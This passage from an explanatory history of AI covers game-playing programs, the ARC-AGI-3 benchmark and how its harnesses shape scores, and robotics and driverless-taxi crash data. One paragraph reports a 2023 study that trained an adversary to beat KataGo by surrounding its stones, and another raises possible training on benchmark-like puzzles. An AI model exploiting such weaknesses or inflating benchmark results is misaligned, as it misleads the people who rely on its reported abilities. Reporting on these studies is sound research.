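All of these methods are consistent with the intractability proofs. Researchers made progress by no longer requiring a method to be exact, work for every possible input and always finish in a reasonable time, all at once. Sampling planners can't prove that there is no path, and a SAT solver that can prove there is no solution may run for longer than anyone is willing to wait. By 2001 this attitude was common enough that a slide in *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Challenges* (Horvitz, 2001) read "NP-Hard doesn't mean intractable". Horvitz and his colleagues were training programs to predict how long a solver would take on a particular problem, instead of relying on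 the problem's complexity class.

Worst-case hardness still causes trouble in some practical problems, which can include surprisingly simple ones. Counting shows that eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. Standard learning solvers cannot use this counting argument. They build proofs by combining clauses, and the shortest such proof for the pigeonhole problem grows exponentially with the number of holes. Even when a short proof exists, a solver may not find it. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) cites a proof that no deterministic method can always find short proofs of this kind quickly unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

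Chip designers face a similar difficulty with multiplication. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) describes multipliers as one of the hardest types of circuit to verify, although practically every processor contains them. Encryption depends on hard problems, but its designers cannot rely on NP-completeness alone, because a code that was hard to break for only a few rare keys would be useless. They look for problems that are hard for almost every key. SAT solvers have not broken the main ciphers that protect internet traffic.

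## Game-playing programs from backgammon to unfamiliar video games

Board games present the same difficulty as planning, with an opponent added. In the early 1980s theorists proved that solving checkers, chess and Go on arbitrarily large boards takes exponential time in the worst case. But real boards have a fixed size, and a program only has to play better than its opponent to win.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

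In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how a computer could choose a chess move. The program looks a fixed number of turns ahead and scores each position it reaches, for example by counting 9 points for a queen, 3 for a knight and 1 for a pawn. It then works backwards, taking the highest score available on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the lowest on theirs. Programmers call this minimax. With 35 legal moves a turn, looking six turns ahead (three by each player) gives 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play.

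Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it 3 points ahead after the opponent's best reply. It now examines move B, and the first reply it tries leaves it only 1 point ahead. The opponent can therefore limit the program's lead to 1 point or less after B, so A is better, and the program can skip the other 34 replies to B.

Pruning saves more work when the program examines the best moves first, because a good move found early rules out more of the others. With perfect ordering, the program needs to look at only about 86,000 lines (2 × 35³). To prove that a move is good, it has to consider every reply by the opponent but only one good answer to each, so only every second turn multiplies the work by 35. Perfect pruning could therefore search nearly twelve turns ahead in the time that plain minimax takes to search six.

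### Chinook and the solution of checkers

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta started work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. Chinook combined alpha-beta search with a formula for scoring positions, called an evaluation function, that the group wrote and tuned by hand. The group also built a database of endgames by working backwards from finished games. For any position with few enough pieces, the database listed the outcome of perfect play.

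The world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost only a handful of games in four decades. He beat the program Chinook in 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. The first six games of their 1994 rematch were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because he was ill with cancer. Chinook became the first program to hold a human world championship, but it had not shown that it was better than Tinsley, who died the following year.

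In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The group calculated and stored the outcome of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached those positions. As with alpha-beta pruning, proving that a player can avoid losing requires only one good answer to each opposing move, so the forward search covered a tiny fraction of the positions. Nobody has done the same for chess, which has vastly more positions.

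### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue also relied on alpha-beta search and a hand-made evaluation function, but it used special hardware. Hsu (1999) writes in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that one of his original aims was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran about a thousand times faster. The first version of Deep Blue had 216 chess chips and lost 4–2 to Garry Kasparov in February 1996. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue* that the team decided the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function. They increased the number of features it recognised, such as trapped pieces and king safety, from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Some of the new features dealt with specific problems from the 1996 games.

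In 1997 Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 chips. One processor searched the first few turns and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a little further and left the last few turns to the chips. The machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. In three minutes it typically looked about 12 turns ahead along every line, and further where one player kept forcing the other's replies. At that speed, searching all 35¹² sequences of 12 turns would take about 850 years, but perfect pruning would reduce this to half a minute.

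Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5 to 2.5. Six games are too few to show which player was stronger, especially since Kasparov had no games by the new version to study and resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon thought he could have drawn. IBM retired the machine without another match. Better evidence came in 2006, when Deep Fritz, a program running on a desktop computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4 to 2. Deep Blue also could not play any other game, because its designers had built the rules of chess into its chips.

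### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two dice can produce 21 different rolls, each with around 20 possible plays, so a program has to consider about 400 possibilities per turn. That makes deep search impractical, and a good program depends on judging positions well. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), Gerald Tesauro of IBM described a neural network that learned this judgement by playing against itself. The program became known as TD-Gammon.

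The network takes a description of the board and outputs V, its estimate of the chance of winning. For each roll, the program tries the legal moves and picks the one that leads to the highest estimate. Nobody tells it which moves were good. Instead, it treats its next estimate, V′, as slightly better informed than V, because the game has moved on, and changes each weight w by

η (V′ − V) ∂V/∂w

where η is a small step size, as in back-propagation. If the network puts its chances at 60 percent and then, a turn later, at 50 percent, this lowers its estimate for the first position a little. On the last move, the actual result takes the place of V′. Over many games, information from the results spreads back to earlier and earlier positions.

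Starting from random weights and a plain description of the board, the network reached a strong intermediate level. Tesauro reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that it came close to the best human players only after he added hand-designed features. According to the encyclopedia entry *TD-Gammon*, a 1993 version had trained on 1.5 million games, and in 1998 the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by 8 points. Luck with the dice could easily account for a margin that small in either direction. Better evidence of the program's quality is that experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices.

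The method did not transfer easily to chess or Go. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) lists the randomness of backgammon among the reasons that learning worked. The dice take the program into new positions even when it plays badly, and they ensure that a game between beginners eventually ends with a winner. They also give similar positions fairly similar chances of winning. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss, which is hard for a network to judge without looking ahead. NeuroChess, a 1995 program by Sebastian Thrun that learned in a similar way, won only about one game in eight against the free program GNU Chess.

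### Random games and the search tree in Go

Alpha-beta programs were weak at Go mainly because nobody could write a good evaluation function. Whether a group of stones survives may depend on a fight that will not finish for another thirty moves. The usual explanation, that Go has about 200 possible moves a turn, accounts for less of the difficulty, since perfect pruning would reduce a six-turn search to a manageable 16 million or so lines.

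In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom used a different kind of search in his program Crazy Stone, which he named Monte Carlo tree search. To estimate how good a position is, the program plays many games from it to the end with more or less random moves and counts the wins. One random game gives almost no information about a position, but thousands give a rough idea of who is ahead. The program also records the results for each early move and plays more of its random games from moves that have done well.

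It must not give up on a good move because of a few unlucky games. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for this in the same year. The program next tries the move with the highest value of

wins / n + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of games that began with that move, N is the total number of games and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and that, after 100 games, move A has won 48 of 80 and move B has won 10 of 20. A's score is 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B's is 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program tries B next, although A has the better record, because it knows less about B.

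Progress was rapid at first. In 2008 MoGo, a French Go program, beat a professional after starting with a nine-stone advantage, and by 2013 Crazy Stone needed only four. But four stones is still a large handicap, and random games gave misleading estimates whenever a group's survival depended on one exact sequence of moves.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to this search. The policy network suggested moves worth considering. Its designers trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, until it could predict the human player's move 57 percent of the time, and then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, after training on millions of positions from self-play games. During a game, AlphaGo explored mostly the moves that the policy network ranked highly,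 and scored positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. This gave AlphaGo the evaluation function that people had been unable to write. In its 2015 match against Fan Hui, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1. In the game he won, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo's policy network had given a very low probability, and AlphaGo then played badly for some time. Because AlphaGo had learned from human games, the match did not show whether a program could reach this level without them.

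DeepMind answered that question in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and, after three days of self-play, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to nil. AlphaZero, which followed in December, used the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). A single network suggested moves and estimated the result, and the program no longer used random games. The search started from the network's suggestions and usually found better moves by looking ahead. DeepMind trained the network to match the moves the search had chosen and to predict who had won, and this training improved the next search.

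In chess, DeepMind first reported that AlphaZero had won 28 games and drawn 72 against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs available. Critics objected that Stockfish had played with little memory and an unusual time limit. DeepMind then held a longer match under fairer conditions, and AlphaZro won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. But its training took a great deal of computation, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to play 44 million games of chess against copies of itself. It also had to be trained separately for each type of game, and it relied on a perfect simulation of the rules.

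Even superhuman Go programs turned out to have weaknesses. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for them in KataGo, a freely available program that uses AlphaZero's method. It won more than 97 percent of its games, often by surrounding a large ring of KataGo's stones without KataGo detecting the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned this strategy and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally. Beating strong players shows that a program can handle the positions that arise in their games, but these are a small fraction of all possible positions.

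### Hidden cards, teams and negotiation

Minimax does not work in poker because the players cannot see each other's cards. A player who bets only with strong hands also does badly, since opponents soon learn to fold. A good strategy therefore chooses actions at random, with the right probabilities. Libratus and Pluribus, programs by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon, found these probabilities with a method based on regret. While practising against itself, the program calculates how much better each alternative action would have done and adds this to a running total for that action. If the totals are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and below zero for folding, it next raises 75 percent of the time and calls 25 percent. In a two-player game, the average of these strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. This guarantee does not extend to the six-player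 game that Pluribus plays, so the evidence that it plays well comes from its results.

| Program | Game | Result | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player poker | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands | One opponent at a time |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker | Came out ahead of professionals over 10,000 hands | Every hand began with equal chips |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II, a war game in real time | Ranked above 99.8 percent of active players | Learned first from recordings of human games |
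| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, with teams of five | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Used 17 of over 100 characters |
| Cicero (2022) | Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances | In the top 10 percent of those who played more than once | Five-minute negotiating rounds |

Meta's Cicero was the first of these programs that had to converse with other players. One part predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, and a language model then wrote messages to fit that plan. The results do not show how much of its success came from persuasion rather than good moves.

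### Games that nobody has explained

All these programs practised the games they would play, often for far longer than a person could. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. People can pick up a new video game in minutes. Language models sometimes seem able to do this too, but they have read a great deal about existing games. According to AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt, who leads the ARC Prize Foundation, has said of tests with Pokémon that success at a well-known game can't show whether a model is learning or recalling what it has read.

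The foundation therefore created ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games have no words or instructions, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is based on this test and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

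The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline is h actions and the AI takes a, the level scores (h/a)², up to a small bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so an AI that finishes only the first three levels, each with twice the human number of actions, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25 percent, or 10 percent.

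When the games came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten human players. In April the foundation changed it to roughly the middle player among those who had finished the level, and the best score became 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model could score about that much by finishing only the first level, at human efficiency, in four of the 55 games the foundation uses to test such models.

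Scores rose sharply over the next few months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports a score of 7.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 0.43 percent for the company's previous model three months earlier. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another.

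The difference lies in the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its actions to the game. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the system condenses the record when it gets too long. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result without them. Access to its earlier work evidently helped more than extra thinking about each move. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

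Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it let Sol keep its reasoning and condense its record. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the result as 38.3 percent. That is nearly five times 7.8 percent, not three times, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted such settings as fair if they are open to every customer and nobody developed them for the benchmark, which seems reasonable. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, while the score with the added settings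 is closer to what a customer would get.

A harness built around particular games may not work on others. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that Opus 4.6 used to score 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and zero on another game. The foundation had hired researchers to build such harnesses. They worked from three other public games, and their strategies suited some of the remaining games but not others. The foundation does not accept scores on the 25 public games as a measure of progress, partly because designers can build knowledge of those games into a harness. Researchers still use the public games to test harnesses, as in *VISTA* (2026).

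What held the early models back is less clear. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the 97.1 percent as evidence that models could see the screen well enough. *DiG-bench* (2026) suggests otherwise. Its researchers rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on the official test, cleared every level. But they could not preserve the spatial puzzles exactly, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The results suggest that handling the grid was a large part of the difficulty in some games, but not necessarily all of it.

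Later models may also have had practice on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is consistent with training on similar puzzles but does not prove it. The same doubt applies to Astra, although with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels in games that were supposed to be new to it.

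September's scores appear to be the latest that ARC Prize has verified. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the launch benchmarks Zvi lists in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* do not include ARC-AGI-3.

### Closed worlds and clear scores

Critics have long objected that games are a poor guide to intelligence because they are closed worlds. The rules are complete, the result is never in dispute, and a computer can play millions of games at no risk. Researchers chose games for the same reasons. In *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro lists clear measures of performance and ease of simulation among the advantages of games. ARC-AGI-3 removes the instructions and the practice but is still a closed world. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's result does not prove general intelligence.

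Deep Blue is not a very convincing example for the usual argument that methods from game-playing programs spread to other fields. APS News (2002) credited its builders with applying what they had learned to other problems that needed enormous computing power, and noted that massively parallel computers were already in use in finance and medicine. But people in those fields had their own reasons to adopt parallel computers, and few had any use for chess evaluation.

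The case is much stronger for learning by self-play. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game. AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of 0s and 1s, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with 47 multiplications instead of the previous best of 49. AlphaProof, which also built on AlphaZero, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it took up to three days. It wrote its proofs in a formal language so that a computer could check them.

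These successes also partly support the critics, because each problem had the useful features of a game. A program could check every answer automatically, so the system could practise without people judging its work. Today's language models learn to reason about mathematics and code in a similar way, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that they can automate a field only if they know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. Much ordinary work gives no such feedback. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

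## Robots from Shakey to driverless taxis and humanoids

A robot has to estimate where things are from noisy, incomplete sensor readings, while a game program is given the position of every piece. Moves in a game have exactly the effect that the rules prescribe, but a robot's wheels slip and people move the furniture. A robot's mistakes can also break the machine or injure someone.

### Moravec's paradox

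In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. According to *The Universal Robot*, a 1991 essay by Hans Moravec, the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, often failed completely, and did worse than a six-month-old baby. Moravec had already observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers at an adult's level but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move, which is now known as Moravec's paradox.

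Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, efficient brain areas for it. Abstract reasoning is so recent that the brain is poorly equipped for it, so people do it slowly and with effort even when it requires little computation. His 1985 essay *Robots That Rove* estimates that the smartest insects have a million brain cells, while forming and interpreting images takes a billion. He later turned such comparisons into estimates of the computing power a robot would need. The computers of the 1970s were far too slow. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes machines that carried out a million instructions a second. A single picture filled their memory, scanning it took seconds, and serious analysis took hours.

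The argument explains well why people misjudged which tasks would be hard. It is less convincing as a way to predict which tasks will be hard for machines, because a skill's evolutionary age does not measure how much computation it takes. Moravec also grouped perception with movement, but image recognition improved quickly after 2012 while picking up and handling objects remained difficult. One likely reason is that the web supplied millions of labelled pictures but has no comparable record of the forces people apply with their fingers.

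### Shakey's plans and Allen's reflexes

When the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks in 1966, it turned to a robot called Shakey, a wheeled tower with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors. Communications of the ACM describes a cycle in which Shakey translated sensor readings into a model of its surroundings, planned within that model, and tried to carry out the plan. To push a block off a platform, Shakey first looked for edges in the camera picture and recorded where the objects were. A planner called STRIPS then used the preconditions and effects of possible actions to search for a sequence that would reach the goal, such as pushing a ramp against the platform, driving up it and pushing the block off. Before each step, another program checked that the step's preconditions still held and called for a new plan if they did not.

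Shakey drove itself, but in rooms its designers had prepared with plain blocks and dark skirting boards that stood out against the walls. Even so, this way of working was very slow. In 1979 Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs without help. It moved about a metre at a time, then stopped for 10 to 15 minutes to process new pictures, which made it too slow to be useful in a room where people were walking about.

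From 1986 Rodney Brooks built robots that had no central model or plan. He stacked simple behaviours in layers, all running at once. How We Get To Next's *AI’s Seismic Shift From Elephants To Ants* quotes his account of the first one, Allen, which had three layers:

- The lowest layer kept it away from obstacles, so Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurried off.
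- The middle layer sent it in a random direction about every ten seconds.
- The top layer used sonar to look for distant places and tried to head towards them.

The robot Allen set its direction by adding two vectors, one for the top layer's intended movement and one for the push from obstacles. If the top layer's command was to go east and an obstacle produced an equally strong push north, Allen went north-east. The top layer then measured the robot's actual movement and sent down a correction.

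This approach needed very little computing power, and it led to the most successful household robot so far. Brooks and his students founded iRobot, which introduced the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early Roombas had no map. They covered a floor by bouncing off furniture, spiralling and following walls until they had probably been everywhere. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Amazon's warehouse robots follow markers on the floor under central control, so How We Get To Next's description of them as direct descendants of Allen is doubtful.

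### Estimating position from unreliable sensors

A robot that only reacts cannot return to a particular room. In the 1990s roboticists began to have programs keep a probability for every place the robot might be, much as Judea Pearl's networks do for burglaries and earthquakes. After each move and each sensor reading, the program updates them:

new belief in x ∝ P(reading | x) × Σ P(x | x′, move) × old belief in x′

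The sum runs over all the places x′ where the robot could have been before the move, and it allows for slipping wheels.

Suppose a corridor runs in a loop past five places, with doors at places 1, 2 and 4. A robot has this map but not its own location, and its door sensor is right 90 percent of the time. It detects a door, so the probability that it is at any given one of the three doors is 31 percent. It moves forward one place, without slipping, and detects another door. Only places 1 and 2 are neighbours that both have doors, so the probability that it is at place 2 rises to 69 percent. It moves forward again and detects a wall, and the three imperfect readings together give an 87 percent probability that it is at place 3.

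Without a map, the program has to estimate the map and the robot's position together, which is harder because an error in one distorts the other. By the late 1990s, such methods worked in crowds. In 1998, Minerva, a robot developed by Sebastian Thrun and colleagues, spent two weeks guiding visitors around a Smithsonian museum.

### Practice in simulation

Probabilistic methods solved much of the problem of locating a robot, and sampling-based planners could find a path for a robot arm. Neither helped much with balance or grip, which depend on friction and on exactly when a foot or finger touches something. Learning by trial and error can handle these problems, but a physical robot would break long before it had fallen enough times to learn to balance.

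Researchers therefore had simulated robots practise first. A program gives a neural network control of a simulated body and rewards it, for example, for moving forward without falling. Since no simulation exactly matches reality, the program varies the friction, the weight of the body parts and the motor delays between attempts. A network that copes with thousands of these variations has a fair chance of working on a real robot. In 2019 a group at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot this way to walk and to get up after a fall.

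In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand solved 60 percent of moderately scrambled cubes but only 20 percent of the hardest. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, and the network learned only how to turn them.

In 2023 an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, though on a course it had practised in simulation. This is probably the closest robotics has come to AI's results in games, and drone racing has many of the advantages of a game, including a fixed course and a clear winner.

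### Models of images, language and action

Simulated practice teaches one skill at a time. To follow an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", a robot also needs to recognise cups and sinks. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model already trained on pictures and text from the web and training it further on a mixture of that material and recordings of robots. People had collected about 130,000 recordings, mostly by operating the robots remotely.

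The key idea behind RT-2 was to write movements as text. It divides each part of a movement into 256 numbered steps. If an arm can move at most 10 centimetres to either side, for example, each step is about 0.8 millimetres, and the number 160 means roughly 2.5 centimetres to the right. The model predicts these numbers the same way it predicts words. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur, although no robot recording had taught it that. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which had not learned from the web. RT-2 used familiar movements on new objects but learned no new movements from the web.

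Groups working on AI models that control robots argue that robots will improve as language models did, with more data and larger networks. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, trained its first model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. In 2025 it tested a later model on wheeled robots with two arms, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in the training data. Later that year it let robots learn from their own attempts and from human corrections. It reported that this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. No one drove the robots remotely in these tests, but the company chose the tasks and scored the results itself.

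In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he thinks that these groups, particularly the makers of humanoids, are collecting the wrong data. People use touch constantly, to find a key in a pocket or to stop a glass from slipping, but most training data consists of pictures and joint positions. He is confident that this will hold for at least ten years, but less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. Tests in unfamiliar homes are a reasonable response to the criticism that robots only repeat what they have practised, but they don't address the objection about touch, because tidying large objects needs little of it.

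### Motorways and deserts

Driving has the longest record of progress in robotics. Carnegie Mellon continued its research on autonomous driving after DARPA abandoned its own vehicle in 1987. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem travelled 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer steered 98.2 percent of the way. They steered the rest themselves and worked the accelerator and brake throughout.

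Later that year Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich took a Mercedes to Denmark and back, about 1,700 kilometres. The computer controlled speed as well as steering, and the car overtook others and reached 175 kilometres an hour. The human driver had to intervene every 9 kilometres on average, though the car once drove 158 kilometres without help. Both cars drove mainly on motorways, which have clear markings and no pedestrians.

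DARPA held races for vehicles with no human on board. In March 2004, fifteen vehicles attempted a 142-mile desert course. None finished, and the best one got stuck after just over 7 miles. In October 2005, five of 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The winner was Stanley, from Thrun's group at Stanford, in 6 hours 54 minutes. Its lasers measured only nearby ground, so it sampled the colour of ground the lasers had found to be flat and searched the camera image for the same colour further ahead. Nobody steered the vehicles remotely, but DARPA gave each team a detailed list of route points two hours before the start. In 2007, six of eleven vehicles finished a 60-mile course on a closed air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and share the roads with other robots and professionally driven cars.

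These results encouraged forecasts that proved far too early. In 2016 Ford promised taxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but on a small scale.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

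Waymo has grown quickly since then. Its paid robotaxi rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 less than two years later (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). That means they doubled about every seven months. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, but nearly half its miles there carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

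Waymo aimed to reach 1 million weekly trips in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* still quoted the earlier figure of over 500,000, so Waymo probably had not announced a million by then. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) gives the number of Waymo service areas as 13, while Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 15. Some are small, such as the Las Vegas area, which Waymo (2026) put at 24 square miles in October.

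Waymo's cars drive themselves, but the service is not fully autonomous because it depends on people for advice and assistance. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Brooks describes a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights. Requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Remote workers can also tell a car to turn left instead of right, though they do not steer it. Gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

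Waymo's competitors are much smaller. General Motors suspended its Cruise taxis in late 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and later closed the business. Amazon's Zoox covers smaller areas than Waymo. In mid-2026, according to Brooks, Tesla's driverless taxis still had a person in the front or in a car following behind.

### What the crash data show

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is the best independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. The comparison is difficult because self-driving companies have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads, then kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police,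 about 22 percent of the remaining 736. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance in the same places, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small.

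Waymo has published a larger comparison of its own, covering 271.3 million miles to June 2026. It had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark includes an allowance for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 percent. The data are weak evidence about deaths, because American drivers cause only a little over one death per 100 million miles and would be expected to cause only about three over Waymo's mileage.

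Injury figures for driverless and human-driven cars are hard to compare because driverless cars often carry no passengers who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 percent of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. Among more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was injured in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the first figure to 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap. This correction rests on only 80 crashes, but it suggests that the reductions in injury crashes are partly due to empty cars. Counts of all police-reportable crashes, like the 68 percent figure, do not have this problem.

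Jang also compared the kinds of crash, which requires no mileage figures. A human-driven car in a rear-end collision is equally likely to be the one in front or the one behind. Driverless cars in rear-end collisions hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. Crashes while turning across another vehicle's path and crashes involving a single vehicle also made up a smaller share of the total for driverless cars than for human drivers. Jang used a language model to classify the crash reports, and it agreed with the regulator's data on crash type only 74 percent of the time, but the rear-end result did not depend on the model's classifications.

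This evidence doesn't cover freeways well, because public freeway rides began only in 2025 and Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways. California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar incidents, and it then suspended freeway rides in other states too. Cars can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in unusual situations, especially when those failures rarely cause a collision.

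### Legs and hands

In 2000, Honda introduced ASIMO, a walking robot 120 centimetres tall. Its software kept it upright by calculating the point on the floor where the forces on the robot would not tip it over, and keeping that point under its feet. This works well when the floor is as the calculation assumes. ASIMO fell while climbing stairs at a Tokyo demonstration in 2006.

DARPA set a harder test after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant. At the 2015 finals of its Robotics Challenge, robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Many fell, some while reaching for a door handle, and only one got up without help. Three of the 23 teams completed every task. The winning team, from the Korean institute KAIST, took 44 minutes with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels.

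Humanoids have become much better at walking since then, largely because of practice in simulation. In April 2025, 21 of them entered a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes, while the fastest man took a little over an hour. The robot fell once and needed three battery changes.

How much these and other demonstrations prove depends on who was in control:

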